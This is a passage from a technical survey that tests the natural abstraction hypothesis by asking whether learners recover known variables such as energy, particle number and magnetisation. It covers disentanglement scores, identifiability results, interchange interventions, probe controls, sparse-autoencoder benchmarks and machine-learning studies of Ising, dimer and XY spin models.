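| $2E$ and $-N$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $E+N$ and $E-N$ | 1 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0 |
| $E^3$ and $N^3$ | 0.6 | 0.77 | 1 | 1 |

Every row counts as a complete success under some class of relabelling. The sum and difference match the known variables up to an invertible linear map, and the cubes match them up to a separate invertible change to each variable. The experimenter therefore has to choose a score that suits the class stated in advance. The uniqueness theorem for natural latents allows any relabelling of the latent as a whole, so a learner that stores $E+N$ and $E-N$ is not evidence against the natural abstraction hypothesis, even though its disentanglement is zero.

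*Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus et al., 2026) tests how these measures behave when their assumptions fail. It defines the internal codes by formula instead of training a learner, so any wrong score comes from the measure. Correlated variables caused some of the worst errors, since the correlation can change a learner's score even when its code stays the same. For example, a learner that stores $2E+N$ and $E+2N$ has an MCC of 0.89 if $E$ and $N$ are independent, but 0.99 if their correlation is 0.9, as it may well be in a gas where more particles bring more energy. The paper derives a formula in which the MCC of a mixed code approaches 1 as the correlation does. A learner that stores $E+N$ and $E-N$ is an exception. Its MCC falls to 0.60 at a correlation of 0.9, because $E-N$ shrinks to zero as the two variables become equal.

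*The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?* (2025) points out that $R^2$ measures predictability, which isn't the same as identification when one variable causes another. For example, if energy equals particle number plus independent noise of the same variance, a learner that stores only particle number gets an $R^2$ of 0.5 for energy.

MCC can also stay high when a learner omits variables. Joshi and colleagues found that it stayed at 1.0 when the code kept only one variable, because it averages only over matched pairs. $R^2$ fell in proportion to the number of variables dropped, as it should. But some omissions are harmless. In their example of an electrical circuit, temperature, resistance, current and voltage have only two degrees of freedom, because temperature fixes the resistance, and resistance and current together fix the voltage. A learner that kept only temperature and current would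 have lost no information. None of the measures they tested reliably detected redundancy that involved several variables at once. This limitation matters for derived variables, because physical laws make many of them functions of one another.

### What unlabelled data can determine

Mixing $E$ and $N$ should count against a learner only if something in its data distinguishes them. Hidden variables are *identifiable* if the data determine them uniquely, up to a stated class of relabellings. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that independent hidden variables are not identifiable from unlabelled observations alone, without assumptions about the model or the data.

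Their theorem concerns two or more independent variables with a joint density $p(z) = \prod_i p_i(z_i)$. It proves that there are infinitely many invertible maps $f$ for which $f(z)$ has exactly the same distribution as $z$, although almost everywhere each output depends on every input:

$$\frac{\partial f_i}{\partial z_j} \neq 0 \quad \text{for all } i, j.$$

For standard normal $E$ and $N$, one such map is a rotation. $(E+N)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(E-N)/\sqrt{2}$ are also independent standard normals, so a builder could have planted them instead and produced the same observations. A learner that separates the variables planted in one world therefore mixes those planted in the other. For other distributions, one can transform each variable to make it normal, rotate, and then reverse the transformation. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) adds that even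 infinite data would not help.

Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models on seven image datasets, using six methods meant to make a network's internal coordinates statistically independent. The random seed and the settings affected the results more than the choice of method did, and there seemed to be no way to identify the good models without labels. A single successful run with planted variables may therefore be due to a lucky seed.

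The theorem doesn't rule out learners that exploit further structure in the world. *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (2019) describes two options. One is to restrict how the world turns hidden variables into observations, for instance to a linear map, though even then the variables can't all be normally distributed, or the rotation would still work. The other is to restrict the hidden variables, as in nonlinear independent component analysis, which tries to recover independent sources from an unknown nonlinear mixture.

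*Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning* (Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner, 2018) assumes that each observation comes with an auxiliary variable $u$, such as the time or the recent history. The sources must be independent given $u$, and their distributions must change with $u$ in enough different ways. The learner is trained to distinguish real pairs of observation and $u$ from pairs in which $u$ has been shuffled.

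It's easy to see why this helps. Suppose that in some stretches of time the variance of $E$ rises from 1 to 4 while that of $N$ stays at 1. During those stretches $E+N$ and $E-N$ have a correlation of

$$\frac{4-1}{4+1} = 0.6,$$

so they are no longer independent given the time, and the learner can rule them out. *On Finite-Sample Identifiability of Contrastive Learning-Based Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2022) notes that $u$ can also be a second, slightly perturbed view of the same sources. The guarantee still allows a separate change to each variable, so a learner may return $E^3$ for $E$. According to *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2026), the original results also hold only in the limit of infinite data, which leaves an experimenter without guidance on how many worlds to simulate. Simulated physics does at least provide a time index for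 free. Whether energy and number are independent given the time is another matter.

### Interventions and new tasks

A network can store a variable that it never uses. To find out, an experimenter can change the stored value and watch the output. In an *interchange intervention*, one runs the network on a world $x'$, copies out the part of its activations thought to hold $Z$, and pastes it into a run on another world $x$. If the identification is right, the network should answer as though $x$ had the value of $Z$ from $x'$. Over $M$ pairs, the *interchange intervention accuracy* is

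$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=1}^{M}\mathbf{1}\left[\hat{y}_k^{\text{swap}} = y_k^{\text{swap}}\right],$$

where $\hat{y}_k^{\text{swap}}$ is the network's answer after the swap and $y_k^{\text{swap}}$ is the answer that the known rules give. In the world of noisy copies, pasting in the stored evidence for a hidden one should raise a forecast of 0.1 that the next cell is a one to 0.9. A swap also handles the cube correctly, because replacing one value of $E^3$ with another works without any linear readout.

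The experimenter still has to find the right part of the activations, usually by training an alignment map that rearranges them into separate variables. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if this map can be arbitrarily complicated, it can match practically any network to any algorithm that solves the same task. The proof's assumptions include that no layer loses information about the input and that the network solves the task. In the paper's experiments, the match didn't require a network that solved the task. The language models had to work out which of two named people was receiving something. A flexible alignment map matched even untrained models to the algorithm with 100% accuracy, while a linear map came close only for the fully trained model.

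That is a strong argument for fixing a simple alignment map in advance and always running it on an untrained network too. Interventions are still useful, since the linear maps did track what the model had learned. But an intervention can also fail to change the answer of a network that does use the hidden bit. A network that still has access to the original cells may recompute the bit after the swap, or may keep a second copy elsewhere.

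The most demanding standard is that the learner relies on the variable when it meets a new task. One measure is how much data this saves. Let $n_{\text{trained}}$ be the number of labelled examples the trained learner needs to reach a given error on a task that depends on $Z$, and $n_{\text{untrained}}$ the number an untrained copy needs. The gain is

$$G = \frac{n_{\text{untrained}}}{n_{\text{trained}}}.$$

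A large gain can mislead, because training may have taught the network something useful other than $Z$. The experimenter should therefore also measure the gain on new tasks unrelated to $Z$. A related check, the inductive-bias probe, tests whether a learner's guesses on new tasks follow the known variable.

Locatello and colleagues found no sign that more disentangled models needed fewer examples for later tasks. This is weaker evidence against recovery than it sounds. A learner that stores $E+N$ and $E-N$ has zero disentanglement, but a linear readout can learn a new task about energy from those two values almost as easily as from $E$ itself.

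### Controls

An untrained network is the cheapest control. It has the same architecture and the same inputs, so whatever a readout finds there can't be due to learning. Pure noise makes a useful second baseline. Joshi and colleagues report an MCC of 0.83 for random codes when there were half as many coordinates as examples, and they warn against using MCC once that ratio exceeds about a tenth. Their own analysis suggests that the ratio is the wrong thing to watch. With $m$ coordinates and $n$ examples, the noise score grows roughly as

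$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln m}{n}},$$

which is under 0.05 for 4,096 coordinates and 8,192 examples, although the ratio there is also a half. The danger is mostly a shortage of examples, and scoring noise of the same dimensions reveals it directly.

Random labels can test how well a probe does by memorising. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained probes to predict parts of speech from the language model ELMo. They then trained the same probes on random tags. Each word in the vocabulary had the same random tag in every sentence, so a probe could do well only by memorising the words. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, while a small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The difference, which they call *selectivity*, was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the network. Selectivity and accuracy can rank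 layers differently. With the linear probe, ELMo's first layer had higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 points against 31.4).

Selectivity relies on hidden assumptions. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task tests only memorisation, because it always gives a word like "love" the same tag, even though the word can be a noun or a verb. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that a prompting-based method reached 74.48% on random tags. That score would make it the least selective method tested and contradict the paper's other evidence.

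The control's random labels also need to be attached to something that recurs. Two simulated gases almost never have the same microstate, so if each microstate had its own random label, no probe could predict the labels of new ones, and every probe would look perfectly selective. It makes more sense to attach the labels to a nuisance variable that does recur, such as the time step. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a similar control for language models. Its probes predict whether transplanting an internal state will lead to a correct answer, which happens more often for states from early in a chain of reasoning. A probe could therefore score well by using position alone, so the researchers built a control by shuffling the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 of the main probes beat their controls, which suggests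 that they use more than position.

In a simulation, one can also remove the variable from the world as a control, which natural data rarely allows. In the world of noisy copies, one could replace the cells with independent fair coin flips, retrain the same learner, and apply the same readout to the majority vote. The cells still have a majority, but computing it no longer helps the learner predict the next cell. If the majority is just as easy to read out as before, the original success wasn't evidence of learning.

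### Sparse autoencoders on planted features

Probes need labels, which an experimenter has only for variables already on the list. A *sparse autoencoder* learns without labels by reconstructing a network's activations as a weighted sum of learned directions, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers hope that each direction is a feature the network uses. By Locatello and colleagues' theorem, such a method needs some assumption, and sparse autoencoders assume sparsity.

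Several studies from 2026 test these tools on artificial activations built from planted directions. These tests involve no learner, so they evaluate only the readout. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) planted 16,384 features in a 768-dimensional space, with correlations between features and a hierarchy in which specific features appear only alongside general ones. It scored each autoencoder by an MCC that compares directions, and by F1, which combines the share of a unit's firings that are correct with the share of the feature's appearances that the unit detects. The best design reached an F1 of about 0.88. Logistic regression trained with labels averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most frequent features, which shows that a linear readout could recover the information.

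The missing labels explain only part of that gap. The autoencoders also had only 4,096 units for 16,384 features, which encourages them to blend features together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso defend this choice by arguing that real language models probably have more features than any autoencoder has units. The design that reconstructed best, matching pursuit, recovered the features poorly, as measured by F1 and MCC. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the features into fewer dimensions, its reconstruction improved but its recovery got worse.

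*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) planted 3,200 features in 100 dimensions and matched each autoencoder to them, with 3,200 units and the correct number of active features. When some features were much rarer than others, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, nearly all of them common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, while another design recovered 3 of the 3,200. The low figures may partly reflect an unusually hard test, because the features are packed more tightly than in the larger SynthSAEBench. A typical random direction has a cosine similarity of roughly 0.35 with its nearest neighbour here, against about 0.15 there.

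The same team then compared trained autoencoders on real language models with versions whose directions or activation patterns they had fixed at random. The random versions scored 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing with a few units, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing the model's behaviour. One of these baselines is only partly random, because it lets each direction move as long as its cosine similarity with the starting point stays above 0.8, which leaves room for a component of 0.6 along a real feature. Even so, the scores are so close that we can't use these standard measures to confirm that an autoencoder has found the right features.

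*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) tested some of those measures using the planted features of SynthSAEBench and a perfect "oracle" that returned the true values of the first 4,096 features. On spurious correlation removal, the oracle scored below 11 of 35 trained autoencoders. Targeted probe perturbation had essentially no correlation with true quality at its standard setting. Its correlation was 0.42 for features that the autoencoders weren't expected to track, where it should have had none.

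Probing with a few units worked much better, but its scores neared the maximum before recovery was complete. Its accuracy on single features was above 0.99 for almost every trained autoencoder, even though their true MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

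## Magnetisation and phases in simulated spin models

Much of the evidence on derived variables comes from spin models, simulated magnets simple enough that physicists have solved some of them exactly. From 2016, physicists trained learners on these models, mainly to see whether machine learning could help map the phases of matter, but the experiments also test the convergence claim.

### The Ising model

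The two-dimensional Ising model is a square grid of spins, each with a value $s_i$ of $+1$ or $-1$. Neighbours that agree lower the energy,

$$E(s) = -J\sum_{\langle i,j\rangle} s_i s_j,$$

where the sum runs over neighbouring pairs and $J$ is the strength of the interaction. At temperature $T$ each microstate has probability

$$P(s) = \frac{e^{-E(s)/kT}}{Z(T)},$$

where $k$ is Boltzmann's constant and $Z(T)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Temperatures from here on are in units of $J/k$.

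Even a 20 × 20 lattice has $2^{400}$ microstates, so experimenters sample them. The Metropolis algorithm picks a spin at random and calculates how much the energy would change if it flipped. It flips the spin if the energy would fall or stay the same, and flips it with probability $e^{-\Delta E/kT}$ if the energy would rise by $\Delta E$. Over a long run, each microstate appears with the right frequency. Successive states are nearly identical, so experimenters have to wait between samples, and the wait is longest near a phase transition. *Physical meaning of principal component analysis for classical lattice systems* (Park, 2024) used about 2,000 attempted flips per spin between samples on a 32 × 32 lattice, or about two million in total.

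The macrovariable of interest is the magnetisation, $m = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i s_i$. It is the model's *order parameter*, a macrovariable whose typical value distinguishes the phases. Few physical systems have an order parameter that anyone can write down analytically, as *Deep Learning in Classical and Quantum Physics* (2025) points out, but this one does. Lars Onsager solved the model in 1944, and the critical temperature is

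$$T_c = \frac{2}{\ln(1+\sqrt{2})} \approx 2.269.$$

Below it, the size of the magnetisation in an infinite lattice is

$$|m| = \left[1 - \sinh^{-4}(2/T)\right]^{1/8}.$$

This gives a magnetisation of 0.911 at temperature 2.0, 0.785 at 2.2, and zero from 2.269 upwards. A finite lattice makes the transition gradual. It also magnetises up as often as down, so experimenters usually average $|m|$.

Below the critical temperature, the sign of the magnetisation is close to a natural latent. At temperature 2.0, a single spin in a large lattice matches the majority about 95.6% of the time, much like one of the noisy copies of a hidden bit. But neighbouring spins still have a correlation of about 0.25 given the sign, so mediation fails for them. Mediation holds approximately for blocks of spins that are far enough apart.

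### Learners without labels

Wang (2016), in *Discovering Phase Transitions with Unsupervised Learning*, sampled 100 configurations at each of 14 temperatures from 1.6 to 2.9 and ran principal component analysis (PCA) on all 1,400 without including the temperatures in the data. On lattices of 20 × 20, 40 × 40 and 80 × 80 sites, one component dominated. Its weights were almost the same at every site, so projecting a configuration onto it gives the magnetisation. On the larger lattices, the projected samples formed three clusters, with high-temperature samples near zero and low-temperature samples on either side.

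Wang did not estimate the critical temperature from the clusters. Hu, Singh and Scalettar (2017), in *Discovering Phases, Phase Transitions and Crossovers through Unsupervised Machine Learning*, used 400,000 configurations at 40 temperatures and found that the first principal component had more than ten times the variance of the second. The average size of the second component peaks near the transition. They extrapolated the position of that peak to an infinite lattice and estimated the critical temperature at 2.278 ± 0.015, which agrees with the exact value.

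A neural network did about as well in *Unsupervised learning of phase transitions* (Wetzel, 2017). The network was a variational autoencoder, which has a penalty that keeps its compressed variables, the latents, close to a standard normal distribution. Wetzel trained it on 50,000 configurations of a 28 × 28 lattice, at temperatures from 0 to 5. With one latent, the latent's value was nearly a linear function of the magnetisation. PCA was slightly more accurate, and an autoencoder without the penalty was clearly worse. Wetzel chose the number of latents to suit each spin model, which gives the learner a hint, but when the network had a second latent, that latent stayed close to zero.

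The average reconstruction error also changed sharply at the transition, and Wetzel proposed it as a universal indicator of phase transitions. *Attention to Order* (2025) applies a similar idea to a transformer trained on Ising configurations without temperature labels. A jump in the training loss and a rise in the entropy of the attention weights (a measure of how widely the network spreads its attention) both place the transition at a temperature of about 2.27. These signals show that ordered configurations are easier to predict than disordered ones, but they don't identify the variable the network uses to predict them.

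The result can also depend on when training stops. In one run reported in *Interpreting learning dynamics of autoencoders* (2026), the network's reconstructions had almost exactly the right magnetisation between steps 681 and 1,000. By step 10,000 the match was noisier, and when training ended at step 100,000, the network overestimated the magnetisation of some validation samples whose true value was close to zero. The paper attributes this to such samples varying mostly over short distances, which makes averages over small areas more useful for reconstructing them than a global average.

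### Why the first component has to be the magnetisation

PCA finds the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix $C_{ij}$. Up and down are equally likely, so each spin averages zero and $C_{ij} = \langle s_i s_j\rangle$. If the lattice wraps round at its edges, every site is equivalent, and this correlation depends only on the displacement $r$ between the two sites. The eigenvectors of any such matrix are the Fourier modes, patterns that vary as a wave with some wave vector $q$ across the lattice, and the eigenvalues are

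$$\lambda_q = \sum_r C(r)\,e^{-iq\cdot r}.$$

In a ferromagnet, where neighbours prefer to agree, no two spins are negatively correlated (a result known as Griffiths' inequality). Since every $C(r)$ is at least zero, the sum is largest when all the terms add up in phase, which happens for the uniform mode, $q = 0$:

$$\lambda_q \le \sum_r C(r) = \lambda_0 = N\langle m^2\rangle.$$

The uniform mode gives every spin the same weight, so the first component is the magnetisation. Each spin has variance one, so the total variance is $N$ and the first component's share is $\langle m^2\rangle$, which is about 83% for a large lattice at temperature 2.0. The same argument applies to a mixture of temperatures, because averaging the covariance matrices preserves these properties.

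Park proves the general link between principal components and Fourier modes, and uses a similar positivity argument for a model of spreading particles. For the Ising model, Park only remarks that the uniform mode should come first. Hu and colleagues had already noticed the Fourier patterns in their data, and called it "not surprising" that an algorithm found such an obvious order parameter.

The learner therefore deserves very little credit for this result. The derivation requires only translation symmetry and positive correlations, not a phase transition. A one-dimensional chain of Ising spins has no ordered phase at any temperature above zero, yet with enough samples its first principal component would also be the average spin. Park shows that calculating the Fourier modes directly, without learning, takes less computation than PCA and is less sensitive to the number of samples, and that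 one configuration can be enough for a very large lattice. As with the hidden bit, a linear probe on the raw spins would also succeed without any learner.

The derivation also makes it less impressive when a new kind of learner finds the same uniform pattern, because that pattern is the likely result for a variable built as a weighted sum of equivalent spins. In *Atom as an Agent* (2026), the spins act as learners and settle on a shared variable through exchanges with their four neighbours. The overlap between the learned weights and a uniform pattern rose from 0.01 to 0.9997, where 1 is a perfect match. The result is still useful because it shows that purely local updates can find a global average.

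In a more interesting test, Wang removed the magnetisation by fixing half the spins up and half down, so that $m$ was always zero. PCA then returned four leading components of similar size, corresponding to the sines and cosines of waves that fit once across the lattice in each direction. At low temperatures this version of the model separates into an up region and a down region, and the four components describe the position and direction of the boundary between them. The sum of their squares distinguishes the two phases. Wang had not known of this quantity beforehand, so the learner did contribute something, although Wang chose to square and add the components after looking at plots of them. The derivation predicts this result too, because the longest remaining waves become the leading components once $q = 0$ is removed.

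How the data are encoded and sampled can also matter. Park shows that if one writes the spins as 1 and 0 instead of $+1$ and $-1$ and doesn't subtract the mean, the leading component's share in this zero-magnetisation model is exactly one half at every temperature. The share therefore can't reveal the transition. *Explaining the Machine Learning Solution of the Ising Model* (2024) says that sampling every temperature equally is essential for finding the right order parameter. That seems too strong with unlimited data, because the uniform mode leads at each temperature and therefore in any mixture of them. Uneven sampling would still change the size of its lead, which could matter when there are few samples.

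### Classifiers and the confusion method

Carrasquilla and Melko (2016), in *Machine learning phases of matter*, used labelled configurations to train a network with 100 hidden units to predict whether a configuration came from above or below the critical temperature. It was right 94% of the time on a 10 × 10 lattice and up to 99% on a 40 × 40 one. They then tested the trained network on a triangular lattice, where its two outputs crossed at a temperature of 3.636, compared with the exact critical temperature of 3.641.

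A smaller version of the network, with three hidden units, was trained to see what such a network learns. The inputs to those units started out scattered and became nearly linear functions of the magnetisation. This is direct evidence that the network recovered magnetisation, and it is stronger evidence than the transfer between lattices. A network that had learned to measure agreement between neighbouring spins instead would also have transferred fairly well, because the average agreement at the transition is similar on the two lattices (0.707 on the square and 0.667 on the triangular).

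Labels require knowing where the transition is. van Nieuwenburg, Liu and Huber (2016), in *Learning phase transitions by confusion*, avoid this by guessing. They propose a transition point $c'$, label everything below it 0 and everything above it 1, train a network on those labels and record its accuracy. They then repeat the process for other values of $c'$. Suppose the data run from $a$ to $b$, the true transition is at $c$, and the network can tell only the two phases apart. If $c'$ lies below $c$, the lower phase contains both labels, and the best the network can do is give that whole phase its majority label. Its accuracy is then

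$$P(c') = 1 - \frac{\min(c-c',\,c'-a)}{b-a}.$$

The paper divides by $c-a$, which gives the accuracy on the lower phase alone. For temperatures from 0 to 4 and a transition at 2, a guess of 1 gives 75% accuracy, 1.5 gives 87.5%, and 2 gives 100%. Guesses at either end also give 100%, because every sample has the same label. The curve therefore looks like a W, and its middle peak marks the transition. When van Nieuwenburg and colleagues trained on random data, the middle peak disappeared, as it should.

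On the Ising model, the peak was off target for a 10 × 10 lattice and reportedly exactly at the critical temperature for a 20 × 20 lattice. A recent analysis by Issa and Scalettar (2026), *Learning by Confusion Locates a Parametrization-Dependent Fisher Information Maximum*, suggests that the exact match was partly luck. They worked out what the best possible classifier would do. The probability of a configuration depends on temperature only through the factor $e^{-E/kT}/Z(T)$, so the energy $E$ contains all the configuration's information about temperature and is all the ideal classifier needs. A trained convolutional network came within 0.005 of the ideal accuracy at the peak.

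The peak closely follows the maximum of the *Fisher information*, which measures how quickly the distribution of configurations changes as a parameter varies. The Fisher information is $C/T^2$ if the samples are evenly spaced in $T$, $C$ if they are evenly spaced in $\ln T$, and $CT^2$ if they are evenly spaced in $1/T$, where $C$ is the heat capacity (with $k = 1$). On a 32 × 32 lattice, the three choices gave peaks whose distances from the true critical temperature differed by a factor of two. With even spacing in $T$, the peak should lie 0.016 to 0.019 too high on lattices between 12 and 32 sites wide, an error too small to notice on a coarse set of temperatures.

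So the confusion method can locate a transition without showing that the network has found the order parameter. *Exploring neural network training strategies to determine phase transitions* (2020) also warns that the method can respond to changes in the data that have nothing to do with a physical phase transition. For example, the one-dimensional chain has a heat capacity per spin of $C = T^{-2}\operatorname{sech}^2(1/T)$. For a long chain, the formulas above therefore predict a confusion peak at a temperature of about 0.48 with even spacing in $T$ and 0.83 with even spacing in $\ln T$, although the chain has no transition at either temperature. They predict no middle peak with even spacing in $1/T$.

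Energy also complicates what a learner ought to find. A data set that mixes temperatures has more than one hidden variable, because two distant blocks in the same configuration share a temperature as well as a direction of magnetisation. The magnetisation reveals both below the transition, but above it the magnetisation is close to zero at every temperature while the energy still varies with temperature, so the magnetisation alone doesn't satisfy mediation. A learner that stored the energy would have found part of the natural latent but would still score badly against the magnetisation. The three-unit network probably learned the magnetisation because a single unit can compute it as a weighted sum of spins, whereas computing the energy requires multiplying neighbouring spins.

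### What a block reveals beyond a buffer

Unlike these learners, the one Koch-Janusz and Ringel present in *Mutual Information, Neural Networks and the Renormalization Group* (2017) is designed to extract information about distant spins. They split the lattice into a small block $\mathcal{V}$, a buffer $\mathcal{B}$ around it, and the environment $\mathcal{E}$ beyond the buffer. A network summarises the block in a few binary variables $\mathcal{H}$, and training adjusts its weights to maximise the *real-space mutual information* $I(\mathcal{H};\mathcal{E})$. The buffer excludes the spins just outside the block, because most of what a block reveals about its surroundings concerns those spins. *Essential difference between 2D and 3D* (2023) gives an upper bound on a block's total information about its surroundings, which grows with the block's boundary multiplied by the distance over which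 spins are correlated.

The method comes from the *renormalisation group*, a set of techniques for working out how systems behave at large scales. In one version, physicists replace each block of spins with a single new spin, ask what temperature the smaller lattice resembles, and repeat. A lattice that starts below the critical temperature looks colder at every step, and one that starts above it looks hotter. It is hard to know which summary of a block to keep. For the Ising model, Leo Kadanoff's classic choice was the majority vote of the block's spins.

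With one binary variable and a 2 × 2 block, Koch-Janusz and Ringel's network weighted all four spins equally, which reproduces Kadanoff's rule. Symmetry also helps here, since the four spins are interchangeable. They applied the procedure up to four times to 128 × 128 lattices. The temperatures moved apart as theory predicts, which let them locate the critical point to within 1%. They also estimated the exponent that describes how fast the correlation length grows near the transition. Their estimate was 1.0 ± 0.15, and the exact value is 1.

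Koch-Janusz and Ringel's harder test used a dimer model, in which rods cover the edges of a lattice so that exactly one rod touches each point. The variables that matter at large scales are coarse patterns in how the rods point, rather than the rods themselves, and these patterns behave mathematically like electric fields. The researchers also added decoys, which were pairs of spins strongly coupled to each other and to nothing else. The network recovered the field patterns and gave the decoys a weight of zero. Networks of the same general type that were trained in the standard way, to reproduce the distribution of the data, learned patterns orthogonal to the fields.

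The comparison separates reproducing the data from capturing long-range information, two goals that coincide in the plain Ising model. A learner that has to reproduce its data gains from modelling strong local regularities even if they affect nothing far away, while one rewarded only for long-range information ignores them. The natural abstraction hypothesis's convergence claim is about ordinary predictors, which are closer to the first kind, and in this world they didn't converge on the right variables.

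Gökmen, Ringel and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical physics through the lens of real-space mutual information*, replaced the original algorithm with a faster one and tested it on a dimer model in which parallel rods attract. At low temperatures the rods line up in one of four arrangements. The learned summaries shared two bits of information ($\ln 4$ nats) with the environment, exactly enough to identify the arrangement. Two bits is also the most that the two binary variables could hold, so this number alone doesn't prove that there was nothing else to find. The learned patterns are better evidence, because one matched an order parameter physicists had already identified for this model, and its average size dropped away above the transition.

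Different training runs produced different pairs of patterns at low temperatures. Each pair still distinguished all four arrangements, so the pairs were relabellings of the same latent. A score that compared variables one by one would have counted some of these runs as failures.

Real-space mutual information is very close to Wentworth's information at a distance. Wentworth keeps all the distant information and asks how large the summary has to be, while the physicists fix the summary's size in advance and keep as much of the information as will fit. They also work from samples, whereas Wentworth's 2021 Gaussian network required a complete description of the system. And they can vary the width of the buffer, which addresses the complaint that taking the distance to infinity discards useful everyday abstractions. In the disordered phase of the Ising model, the information falls off exponentially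 as the buffer widens. In the high-temperature phase of the dimer model, it falls off only as a power law, so there is no obvious distance at which to stop.

*Minimizing couplings in renormalization by preserving short-range mutual information* (2021) offers an alternative to preserving long-range information. It argues that to keep the interactions between the new, larger-scale variables simple, one should preserve the information a block shares with its immediate boundary. Spins affect the rest of the lattice only through their neighbours, so a summary that keeps everything relevant to the boundary leaves no unexplained correlations that would require new long-range interactions. A summary chosen for distant prediction may therefore make the rules at the next level more complicated, so the best coarse-graining depends on whether one wants to predict distant events or have a simple theory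 of the summaries.

### Gauge theory and vortices

In the Ising gauge theory, the spins sit on the edges of a square lattice, and the energy depends on the product of the four spins around each small square, or *plaquette*:

$$E = -J\sum_{p}\prod_{i\in p} s_i.$$

Flipping all the spins on the edges that meet at one lattice point changes two spins in each adjacent plaquette, so the product of the spins around every plaquette stays the same. For any two different spins, there is a point where this operation flips only one of them. Their correlation must therefore equal its own negative, so it is zero at every temperature. The covariance matrix is the same for perfect order as for pure noise, so PCA cannot distinguish them. The product around a plaquette is a small version of the parity discussed earlier.

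Carrasquilla and Melko trained networks to distinguish zero-temperature ground states of this model from completely random configurations. Their fully connected network did no better than guessing on new samples. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every position, classified all 10,000 test configurations correctly. Its filters covered 2 × 2 patches of each of the lattice's two sets of edges, so the architecture already grouped nearby spins together.

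Carrasquilla and Melko then found that the successful network had learned the local rule but not the global structure of the ground states, a pattern of closed loops that physicists consider the interesting feature of this phase. When they flipped spins at regular intervals, which broke some plaquettes but kept the global order, overall accuracy fell to 50% or 55%. When they cut ground states into four pieces and stitched together pieces from different states, which disrupted the loops but left most plaquettes intact, the network still classified the results as ground states with high confidence.

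This was a sensible solution because a random configuration satisfies each plaquette with probability one half, so a network that checked only ten plaquettes would misclassify about one random configuration in a thousand. Learning the labels did not require learning about loops, so the network could reach perfect accuracy without learning anything about the macrovariable the physicists had in mind.

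In the XY model, each spin is an arrow that can point in any direction in a plane, and the energy is $-J\sum_{\langle i,j\rangle}\cos(\theta_i-\theta_j)$. In three dimensions, the model magnetises much as the Ising model does. Wetzel's autoencoder, which had two latent variables, was trained on 10,000 configurations of a 14 × 14 × 14 lattice. It placed low-temperature samples around a circle, and the distance from the centre tracked the size of the magnetisation.

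In two dimensions, an infinite XY lattice has no magnetisation at any temperature above zero. Its transition, at about 0.892, involves *vortices*, points around which the arrows make a full turn. At low temperatures, vortices form pairs whose two members turn in opposite directions, and at the transition the members of each pair separate. When Hu and colleagues ran PCA on the arrows of a 30 × 30 lattice, they found two equal components that together measured the overall magnetisation, which is nonzero only because the lattice is finite. PCA can't detect vortices from the arrows because it only computes weighted sums of its inputs, and finding a vortex takes a nonlinear calculation.

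Hu and colleagues therefore did that calculation themselves. For each plaquette they added up the changes in angle around its four sides and recorded $+1$ for a vortex, $-1$ for one turning the other way, and 0 for neither. PCA still found no dominant component, because the positive and negative vortices cancelled out. A clear component appeared only when they recorded 1 for a vortex of either kind, and it measured the number of vortices. The plot still looked more like a gradual change than a phase transition, since the number of vortices doesn't show whether they are still in pairs.

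## Conserved quantities and state variables in simulated particles and gases

The Metropolis algorithm samples a magnet's states without simulating any real motion, so the spin experiments provide little evidence about which information is preserved as a system evolves. Simulated particles follow laws of motion that keep some quantities exactly constant.

### Elastic balls in a box

Wentworth's model case of an abstraction is a box of billiard balls that never lose energy to friction or collisions. Suppose the balls have radius $R$ and stand in a line a distance $L$ apart, and a player hits the first one at an angle that is wrong by a tiny amount $\Delta\theta$. When it reaches the second ball it is off course by $L\Delta\theta$, so it strikes off centre, and the second ball leaves with an angular error of about $(L/2R)\Delta\theta$. After $k$ collisions the error is roughly

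$$\Delta\theta_k \approx \left(\frac{L}{2R}\right)^k \Delta\theta.$$

If the gaps are ten ball-widths long, each collision multiplies the error by ten, so an aim accurate to a ten-billionth of a radian is useless after ten collisions. Collisions at random angles make the error grow even faster.

The total energy, by contrast, stays the same, because collisions only pass energy from one ball to another. Someone who knows the total to within 1% at the start still knows it to within 1% a million collisions later. The number of balls and the volume of the box also stay the same. These three quantities are the state variables of an ideal gas. Wentworth claims that they summarise everything we can measure about the gas now that is relevant to its distant future.

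The particles' motion is reversible, so it destroys no information, but forecasts of the distant future depend on digits of the starting positions that nobody can measure. *Maybe insensitive functions are a natural ontology generator* illustrates this with a random function that turns a million input bits into one output bit. Someone who knows the function and all but $k$ of the input bits has only about $0.72 \times 2^{-k}$ bits of information about the output, which is less than a quadrillionth of a bit when $k = 50$. Nearly all functions are this sensitive, and energy is one of the rare exceptions. A random function is only a loose analogy for a gas, but it explains why few quantities remain predictable over long times.

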